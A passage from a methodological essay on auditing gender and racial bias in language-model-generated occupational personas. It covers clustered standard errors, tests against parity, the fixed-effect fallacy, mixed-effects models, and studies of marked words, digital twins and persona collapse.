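| Hispanic, ordinary fit | 0.218 | 0.178 | 0.256 | 0.294 |
| Hispanic, robust fit | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.020 |

In the ordinary fit, DeepSeek's standard errors are 1.0 to 1.7 times as large as those of the other models. In the robust fit, they are about three to five times as large.

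The absolute sizes of the standard errors also show that the robust fit is about as precise as it could be if every persona were independent. The intercept of a logistic regression on N independent labels has a standard error of at least 2/√N. For 410,000 labels this minimum is 0.0031, and the tables give 0.003 for White workers in Gemini and Mistral. For DeepSeek's 41,000 labels the minimum is 0.0099, and the table gives 0.012.

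Van der Linden and colleagues write that their regressions "weight occupations rather than raw sample size". This agrees with the ordinary fit but, judging from the published tables, seems not to hold for the robust fit, which supplies the main results and their significance stars. The analysis scripts would show which formula the researchers used.

A standard error based on personas shows that the fitted intercept would barely change if somebody sent GPT-4 the same prompt for the same 41 occupations again. It doesn't show how much the intercept would change with 41 other occupations.

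### A test against 50 percent

A second problem with the p-values is that the one published for GPT-4 tests whether women make up half of its personas at the median occupation, not whether their share matches the labor market. Women make up about 36 percent of workers in that occupation. Dividing the intercept of –0.137 by its standard error of 0.226 gives a z-score of –0.61. The two-sided p-value for that score is 0.54, which matches the table, so the test compares the intercept with zero, and zero on the log-odds scale means a share of 50 percent.

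This may have come from the study that the audit used as a model. Kay and colleagues also tested the intercept against zero, but they centered their regression on an occupation that is 50 percent women, so an intercept of zero meant parity. Their estimate was –0.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from –0.45 to –0.07, so the shortage of women in the image results was statistically significant. Van der Linden and colleagues centered theirs on the median occupation but apparently still tested the intercept against zero.

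GPT-4's result for women is easy to misread. The audit marks the shift of +10.7 points with three stars, its sign for very strong evidence. But the stars come from a test against 50 percent, and the fitted share is about 47 percent, so they mean that the share of women is significantly below half.

For a test against parity, zero has to give way to the log-odds of the benchmark share. For 36 percent, that is ln(0.36/0.64), or –0.575. The ordinary fit then gives z = (–0.137 + 0.575)/0.226, or about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Doing the same for every group and model gives these z-scores, if the ordinary fit uses the same medians as the robust one:

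| Group | Median benchmark share | GPT-4 | Gemini | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 36% | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| White | 79% | –6.2 | –12.1 | –6.1 | –3.6 |
| Black | 11% | –6.3 | –6.0 | –3.8 | –6.5 |
| Hispanic | 18% | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Asian | 4% | –1.2 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The audit's main findings for White and Black workers hold up well. In GPT-4, the fitted share of White workers is clearly below the 79 percent benchmark. The published p-value for this group is 0.847 in the ordinary fit, which looks like no effect only because the fitted share happens to be close to 50 percent.

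The evidence for Hispanic overrepresentation is also fairly good. For Asian workers, only Gemini's excess is clear. With 20 tests, we would expect about one z-score beyond 1.96 by chance, so DeepSeek's z-score of 2.4 is weak evidence. For women, no model differs significantly from parity at the median occupation. The 41 occupations are too few and too varied to show whether these models generally write too many women there.

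Even these z-scores may be slightly too large. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters, because they tend to underestimate the error with fewer.

The tests of the slope β have a similar flaw. For women in Gemini, the ordinary fit gives a slope of 4.68 with a standard error of 0.92, and the published p-value of 0.00006 matches a test against 1. But the regression predicts log-odds from plain percentages. If a model reproduced every benchmark share b exactly, its slope at b would be 1/(b(1 – b)), which is 4.3 at the median occupation for women and never less than 4, so the test would reject even a perfect model. Compared with 4.3, Gemini's slope shows no clear exaggeration, but the slopes of the other three models, between 9.6 and 11.5, still show it.

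### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists had the same problem. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticized experimenters who tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about language in general, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An effect is fixed if the researcher is interested in the particular values tested. It is random if those values are a sample from a larger population, so that another sample could give a different result.

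Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell an example that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose people find nouns and verbs equally easy to spell. One researcher tests many people on some nouns and some verbs and finds the nouns significantly easier. Another uses different words and finds the verbs significantly easier. Both results are correct for the words tested, but neither holds for nouns and verbs in general. Recruiting more people would only make each researcher more certain of a conclusion that doesn't generalize.

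Personas correspond to the people in this example, and occupations to the words. Two auditors who chose different lists of 41 occupations could report opposite gaps for women, both with very small p-values.

Ball and colleagues showed that the wording of a prompt can matter as much. They asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in a list of 15 words, each either "mango" or "peach". It answered correctly for 61.2 percent of 500 random lists, but was right 88.6 percent of the time when they put the list before the question. That change of 27 points is far larger than the usual margin of error for the first figure, about ±4 points. With 20 items, accuracy fell from 48.2 to 29.6 percent when they replaced the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra".

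The usual margin of error is therefore only a lower bound, because it measures how much the result would vary if a repetition changed only the random lists. The margin for the audit's occupation shares is also a lower bound. With 10,000 personas, it is at most one percentage point, provided that the next researcher uses exactly the same instruction.

Unlike counting, inventing a nurse persona has no right answer, so the effect may not be the same size. But van der Linden and colleagues cite earlier work in which small paraphrases substantially changed how models represented groups. They limit their claims to the one prompt they used and recommend that future audits use about five to ten paraphrases.

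The audit avoids the opposite mistake, taking one output as typical of everything a prompt can produce. A user who judges a model by one persona makes this mistake. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares it to Clark's fallacy.

The researchers also chose the four models. If the models were a random sample of language models, the fact that all four generate Hispanic housekeepers would count as four independent observations. But if this similarity comes from shared training data, as van der Linden and colleagues suspect, it counts as fewer than four, because the models resemble one another for the same kind of reason that personas from one occupation do.

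### These 41 occupations and occupations in general

Treating occupations as fixed is not a fallacy if the claim concerns only those occupations. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues, who showed that the need to adjust for clusters depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned treatments, not just on whether members of a cluster are alike.

The variance formula that Qiu uses makes this precise. When researchers draw t sources at random out of T, the differences between sources contribute

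(1 – t/T) · σ_b² / t

to the variance of an average, where σ_b is the standard deviation between sources. If the study includes every source it is about, t equals T and the term is zero.

For a claim about the average gap over these 41 occupations, T is 41. The only remaining uncertainty comes from the randomness of the personas, and with 10,000 per occupation, the standard error of one model's average is at most 0.08 percentage points. For a claim about the 535 occupations that Kay and colleagues started from, T is 535. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 30 points across occupations (an invented figure), the standard error of the average would be about 4.5 points, more than 50 times as large as for the 41 occupations alone.

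The second figure is optimistic, because the formula assumes a random draw, which the audit's list was not.

The same 410,000 personas could have covered far more occupations. Dividing them among 535 occupations would give about 766 each, enough to put the standard error of every share below two points. Some of the smallest occupations have no usable benchmark, but the audit could have measured nearly all the others directly, leaving little need to generalize. Large numbers per occupation are mainly useful for rare labels. For example, one in a thousand Gemini housekeepers is not Hispanic, so a sample of 766 might well include no non-Hispanic housekeepers.

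### A model with a term for each source of variation

Researchers now usually avoid Clark's fallacy with a mixed-effects or multilevel model, which estimates fixed and random effects together. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recommends such models for testing language models on math problems. Kay and colleagues had already used one, with occupation as a random effect, to study how professional or attractive the people in search results looked.

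For the audit, such a model could give persona i of occupation o from language model m a label, such as "woman", with probability π, where

ln(π / (1 – π)) = ln(b / (1 – b)) + δ + γ · x + u + w

The terms are:

- b, the benchmark share in the occupation. Starting from its log-odds means that a model matching the labor market has zeros for everything else.
- δ (delta), the language model's general tendency to write more or fewer women than the labor market.
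- x, the log-odds of b minus their value at the median occupation, and γ (gamma), which is positive if the language model exaggerates the differences between occupations.
- u, the occupation's own departure, shared by all four language models. Its standard deviation over occupations is σ_u.
- w, what is left over for one pairing of language model and occupation, with standard deviation σ_w.

The individual persona comes in as a random draw with probability π. Each claim about the audit then has its own answer in the model:

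| Claim | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Mistral's next chef will probably be a woman | π for Mistral's chefs |
| Mistral writes more women than the labor market over these 41 occupations | The mean of π – b over the 41 |
| Mistral tends to write more women in occupations in general | δ for Mistral |
| Mistral exaggerates differences between occupations | γ for Mistral |
| All four language models favor women as chefs | u for chefs, together with the four values of δ |
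| Mistral would write too many women in an occupation nobody has tested | δ for Mistral, together with σ_u and σ_w |

Adding personas makes the estimate of π more precise but barely improves the estimates of δ, γ, σ_u or σ_w. Their precision depends on how many occupations the audit includes.

A clear general tendency can still be a poor guide to a new occupation. GPT-4's ordinary fit puts women about 0.44 above parity on the log-odds scale. Suppose δ were known to be exactly 0.44 and occupations varied normally around it with a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure). GPT-4 would then write too many women in only 59 percent of occupations near the median and too few in the other 41 percent.

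When every persona in an occupation has the same label, the log-odds are infinite, and the estimate depends heavily on assuming that u and w follow bell curves. The equation also treats each language model's δ as fixed. Estimating how much language models vary in general would require many more than four of them. *GYROval* reports that even with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time do so 8 to 12 percent of the time.

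The equation has no term for the wording of the prompt, because the effect of a single wording can't be separated from δ. An auditor who used several wordings could add that term. They could then use generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source and how many wordings, for example, a study needs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies this method to language models that grade learners' use of a second language.

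Generating 1,000 personas with each of ten wordings would have taken no more computation than generating 10,000 with one. Even 100 personas per wording, a tenth of the computation, would give a standard error of at most five percentage points for each wording's share, small enough to detect a change as large as the one Ball and colleagues found.

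## What studies of individual personas find that group shares miss

Counting personas' labels cannot show how a model describes the people it labels, no matter how many personas an audit generates. Van der Linden and colleagues expected the names, motivations and biographies in the 41-occupation audit to contain further stereotypes but left them for later research. Other researchers have analyzed such texts, but many of their results also describe groups.

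### Gendered wording in biographies

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, distinguish who appears in a model's texts from how the texts describe them. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate texts with and without a stated gender. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in many occupations (63 in the first version of the study). Some prompts specified a woman, a man or a non-binary person, while others gave only the occupation.
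2. Assign a gender to each text whose prompt gave none. A program counts pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." In a test on texts with a known gender, it was right more than 99.6 percent of the time.
3. Find the words that distinguish women from men, separately for the texts with and without a stated gender, and measure how similar the resulting word lists are.
4. Group the distinguishing words by meaning and compare them with stereotypes and harms that social scientists have described.

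The third step adapts a method from *Marked Personas* (2023), by Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, who found, for example, that "petite" and "silky" distinguished descriptions of Asian women. The method gives every word a score. In the version that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues use for their study of race, the score is

δ = [ln((c₁ + p) / (N₁ – c₁ + P – p)) – ln((c₂ + p) / (N₂ – c₂ + P – p))] / √(1/(c₁ + p) + 1/(c₂ + p))

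Here c₁ and c₂ are the word's counts in the two groups' texts, N₁ and N₂ are those texts' total word counts, and p and P are the word's count and the total word count for the whole collection. Adding p and P keeps rare words from getting extreme scores by chance. A word with a score above 1.96 is "marked" for the first group.

Suppose "heritage" occurs 40 times in 10,000 words about Hispanic personas, 10 times in 10,000 words about White personas, and 80 times in the whole collection of 100,000 words. Its score is about 2.1, so it counts as a marked word for the Hispanic personas.

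Mickel and colleagues adjusted the method to filter out common words such as "the". They converted the marked words to vectors, so that words with similar meanings lie close together. For each word marked for women in the texts without a stated gender, they found the nearest word in the list for stated women and the nearest in the list for stated men. Their bias score is the average distance to the women's list minus the average distance to the men's list. A negative score means that the wording is more like texts about stated women than texts about stated men. If the average distances for nurses were 0.20 and 0.35, for example, the score would be –0.15.

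Averaged over all models and occupations, women outnumbered men in the texts without a stated gender. The bias scores for women and men also differed significantly, so the models described the two differently even when the user had not mentioned gender. On average, this pattern was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5. Some of the marked words, such as "compassionate" and "empathetic" for women, match known stereotypes.

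A model can therefore move closer to the labor statistics while producing more stereotyped personas. Suppose it describes a fifth of its women doctors as inspirations to others, and a new version raises the number of women from 200 to 450 per 1,000 doctors without changing how it describes them. Women make up 46 percent of real doctors, so the gap shrinks from –26 percentage points to –1. But the number of women described as inspiring rises from 40 to 90.

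### Racial markers in the foreground

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared 1,512 model-generated personas with texts by real people. In a survey that did not mention AI, they asked 126 participants from a range of US racial and ethnic groups six open questions, such as how they would describe themselves and their average day. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant. One prompt gave only the participant's race, a second added age, a third also added gender, and a fourth also added occupation, nationality and relationship status.

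In a close reading, the researchers found that the models emphasized race, while people wrote more about their values, relationships and experiences. The marked words fit this reading. "Abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "heritage" appeared more often in Hispanic personas than in White ones, as did "resilience", "jazz" and "Atlanta" in Black personas. People of all groups mostly used everyday words such as "work" and "people".

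The models' texts were also more positive. On a scale from –1 to +1, one sentiment-analysis program scored Hispanic personas 0.81 on average, compared with 0.48 for the texts by Hispanic participants. The researchers argue that praise for strength or cultural pride makes a stereotype harder to notice.

The comparison is weakened because the prompts told the models which race to portray, while the survey gave participants no such cue. A model given only a race has little else to write about. That can't fully explain the racially coded words, because they also appeared when the prompt gave a full profile. But the prompt in the 41-occupation audit never mentions race, so the biographies of its Hispanic nurses may differ from those written for a stated race. Generating texts with and without a stated race, as Mickel and colleagues did for gender, would test this.

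The two studies mix results about single texts with results about groups:

| Result | Study | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of a text | Mickel and colleagues | One text |
| Race in the foreground (close reading) | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | One text at a time |
| Positive tone | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | One text, then averaged by group |
| Marked words | Both | All the texts of two groups |
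| Similarity of word lists | Mickel and colleagues | Lists from four groups of texts |
| Variety within a group | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | All pairs of texts in a group |

Marked words are easy to mistake for findings about individual personas. The 40 uses of "heritage" in the example could come from 50 biographies of 200 words each. Forty biographies might use the word once each, or five might use it eight times each. The score is the same, but the word appears in 80 percent of the biographies in the first case and 10 percent in the second. As with Robinson's census tables, the totals don't show how the individual cases are distributed. Anyone with the texts can count how many contain the word.

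Variety can be measured only across several texts. With only race in the prompt, White personas scored 1.684 for variety and Asian personas 1.110, while the texts by White and Asian participants scored 1.917 and 1.857. The published formula gives an average that can barely exceed 1, so these figures must use some other scale. The Asian personas could be expected to vary somewhat less than the human texts, because they came from repeated requests with the same one-word description, while the human texts came from 26 different people. But the White personas also came from repeated requests, so this doesn't explain why they varied so much more than the Asian personas.

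### Simulated people with real counterparts

Each of these 1,512 personas was based on a participant, but the researchers compared groups of texts and did not check how closely each persona resembled its own participant. Researchers who study "digital twins" do check this. A digital twin is a language model given information about a real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would.

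Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, preferences and other traits. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers, then compared its answers with the person's own on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. They also tested a version with only 14 demographic facts, an "empty" version with no personal information, and random answers.

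| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None (empty persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, with that distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The researchers could calculate accuracy for 161 of the outcomes. Correlation measures whether the twins of people who give higher answers also give higher answers.

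Hundreds of answers about a person raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The empty persona was almost as accurate. An accuracy near 0.75 requires no knowledge of the person. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, a program that always chose the midpoint would also score 0.75.

The full persona did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without a gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. Whether their twins answer 3 and 3 or 3 and 5, each twin is one point off, but only the second pair shows who gave the higher answer. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 is weak, and the researchers compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

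They also tested whether the twins relied on stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full persona's answers differed on average by 0.132 from the demographics-only persona's, 0.175 from the empty persona's and 0.252 from the real person's. The distance to the human proves little by itself, because two outputs of the same model would tend to resemble each other anyway. The smaller distance to the demographics-only persona than to the empty one is more informative, because it suggests that demographics account for much of what the personal information changed, although the full persona included the same demographic facts.

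### Good group fit with poor individual fit

Twins can match a group's totals, such as 50 yes answers out of 100, even if every individual prediction is wrong.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much of twins' apparent success comes from matching averages. They split each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In the data from Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answers to 133 questions matched the human averages fairly well, with a correlation of 0.774. But the twins explained only 4.4 percent of the variance in people's deviations. Across four datasets, this figure ranged from 1.8 to 10.8 percent.

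In all four, a simple baseline that predicted each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The baseline had the advantage of using real answers to the same question. But it used no information about the person whose answer it predicted, so a high accuracy score is not evidence that a model's predictions reflect anything specific to that person.

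*Twin-2K-500* (2025) reported an accuracy of 71.7 percent, which was 88 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. But for the same dataset, Ahn and colleagues found that the twins explained 5.3 percent of the variance in deviations. Repeated answers showed that 61.2 percent of this variance was stable, so the twins captured about 9 percent of what a perfect predictor could have captured.

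The twins did contain some information about their own counterparts. Using the data from Peng and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions for each participant to someone else. Across 10,000 such reassignments, the figure fell from 4.4 percent to at most 0.04 percent.

Better group fit can come with worse individual fit. Peng and colleagues had also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. Ahn and colleagues found that this raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the trained version captured less of how particular people differed from others on particular questions, and that part of the explained variance fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

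Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got better results with different data. In *Synthetic Personalities*, they built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, only slightly higher than Peng and colleagues found, but the best correlation was 0.590, about three times as high. The kind of question may explain part of this, since the German twins answered held-back questions from the same survey, while the American twins answered questions from entirely new studies. Twins can therefore fit individuals better than Peng and colleagues found, though accuracy alone would hardly have shown the difference.

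### Persona collapse

Personas that seem reasonable individually can also be badly wrong as a group. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, gave language models profiles from a pool of 2,414 real Turkish survey respondents and had each simulated person make choices independently. In a simulation of a past national election, the largest party received 88.0 percent of the votes, compared with 42.6 percent in reality.

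When Özkan instead asked a model directly for the distribution of votes, its estimate was close to the official result. He attributes this to memory, because the result was well known before the model's training ended. A model may therefore match aggregate figures, including well-known labor statistics, by reproducing memorized totals.

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "persona collapse" to mean the loss of differences between personas that should behave differently. They gave eight models 1,144 invented profiles with 26 attributes each, including age, politics and hobbies. The models answered a 44-question personality test, judged moral scenarios and wrote introductions in character.

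For the personality test, the researchers compared the personas with 2,058 real people. Coverage, the proportion of real people whose answers were close to those of at least one persona, ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. Even for Qwen3-4B, the model with the highest coverage, the personas' answers varied along only about 7 independent dimensions, compared with 14 for people's answers. Generating more personas barely helped.

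Following the profile closely did not prevent collapse. The researchers assigned each persona low, neutral or high levels of five personality traits. The models that reproduced these levels most reliably did so by exaggerating them into caricature. They put the averages of the "high" and "low" personas more than six standard deviations apart, although psychologists already call a difference of two "huge".

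The introductions most closely resemble the biographies in the 41-occupation audit. On average, they mentioned the persona's gender 89 percent of the time and country 86 percent, but age only 30 percent and social class 23 percent. The profile contained all four, so the models left out information they had been given.

Xiao and colleagues also had each model write three introductions for every persona and measured how much of the variation in style was between personas. In MiniMax-M2-Her, a model designed for role-play, only 17 percent was. The rest was among introductions for the same persona, so much of what made an introduction distinctive was chance. The between-persona share was highest in Qwen3-4B, at 51 percent, but that model's introductions followed a rigid template. Most of the eight models were small, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these numbers may not apply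 to the models in the audit.

### What carries over to an invented nurse

An occupational persona has no real counterpart to compare it with, so the twin studies' measure of accuracy doesn't apply to it, and those studies can't supply an error rate. But they show that a model can get a population's averages roughly right and still convey little about how its members differ. Even if the nurses a model generates matched the labor statistics perfectly, that wouldn't be evidence that their biographies were varied or thoughtful.

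Several of the other measurements need no counterpart. A researcher could count how many nurse biographies mention social class. They could also fix a nurse's name, age and ethnicity and request the biography several times. If these versions differ as much as biographies of different nurses do, the researcher can learn little from the details about how the model portrays that particular nurse.

A user who sees only one persona can't make any of these comparisons. A Hispanic nurse who learned resilience from her abuela may seem warm and specific. The user can recognize the formula only after seeing other nurses who also learned resilience from a grandmother. Omissions are even harder to notice, because a biography that leaves out money or class doesn't look incomplete. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite earlier research in which evaluators found generated personas believable and relatable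 even though the personas were biased in features such as age and occupation.

### When one persona is stereotyped

Suppose the model could have written either of two biographies for Elena Torres, the invented nurse from the first section. In one, her heritage taught her resilience, her abuela inspired her to become a nurse, and she now gives back to her vibrant community. In the other, she moved to night shifts to pay off a car, repairs old radios and is tired of training new managers. Both versions of Elena are Hispanic women and nurses, so they count identically in an occupation share, and the share can't be used to tell whether one is more stereotyped than the other.

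A demographic label and a job aren't enough to judge a persona by either. About half of real housekeepers are Hispanic, so a Hispanic housekeeper is an ordinary persona, even when she comes from a model whose housekeepers are almost all Hispanic.

A single text can contain a stereotype, whereas underrepresentation can only occur across a set of texts. Readers can recognize a stereotyped character in a novel without surveying the author's other books. A critic who calls a persona stereotyped should be able to name a common belief about the group and show that the biography depends on it. One mention of a grandmother is weak evidence, since many people are close to their grandmothers. The evidence is stronger if almost everything in Elena's biography follows from the label "Hispanic woman" and little is particular to her.

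Readers may disagree about whether a biography contains stereotypes, so several should judge each one independently. Adding biographies by human writers, without telling readers which are which, would show how readily the same readers find stereotypes in human writing.

A different claim is that the model included a detail because of the label. One text can't establish this, however crude it is. It requires many biographies from prompts that differ only in the stated ethnicity. The bounds on the probability of necessity, which earlier compared a model's labels with the labor market, then apply to details. Here are two with invented frequencies:

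| Detail | Hispanic nurses | White nurses | Share of the Hispanic nurses with the detail who would have lacked it as White nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Abuela" | 60% | 1% | 98 to 100% |
| "Compassionate" | 60% | 50% | 17 to 83% |

The label almost certainly explains "abuela" in any one of these biographies, but it may well have nothing to do with "compassionate". Even so, "abuela" doesn't prove a stereotype, because a fair portrayal would also use a Spanish word for grandmother more often in stories about Hispanic families. To argue that the model overuses the word, a researcher would need to know how often real Hispanic nurses mention their grandmothers when they describe themselves. Even then, the overuse would describe the whole set of biographies, and a particular nurse's abuela could still be a good detail.

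A user can run a small version of this test. After noticing a suspicious theme in Elena's biography, the user could request biographies of five new Hispanic nurses and five new White ones in separate conversations. If the theme appears in all five Hispanic biographies and none of the White ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the theme were unrelated to ethnicity and appeared in five of the ten biographies, those five would all be the Hispanic ones only once in 252 times. The user has to choose the theme before reading the new biographies, because any two sets of five texts will differ in something.
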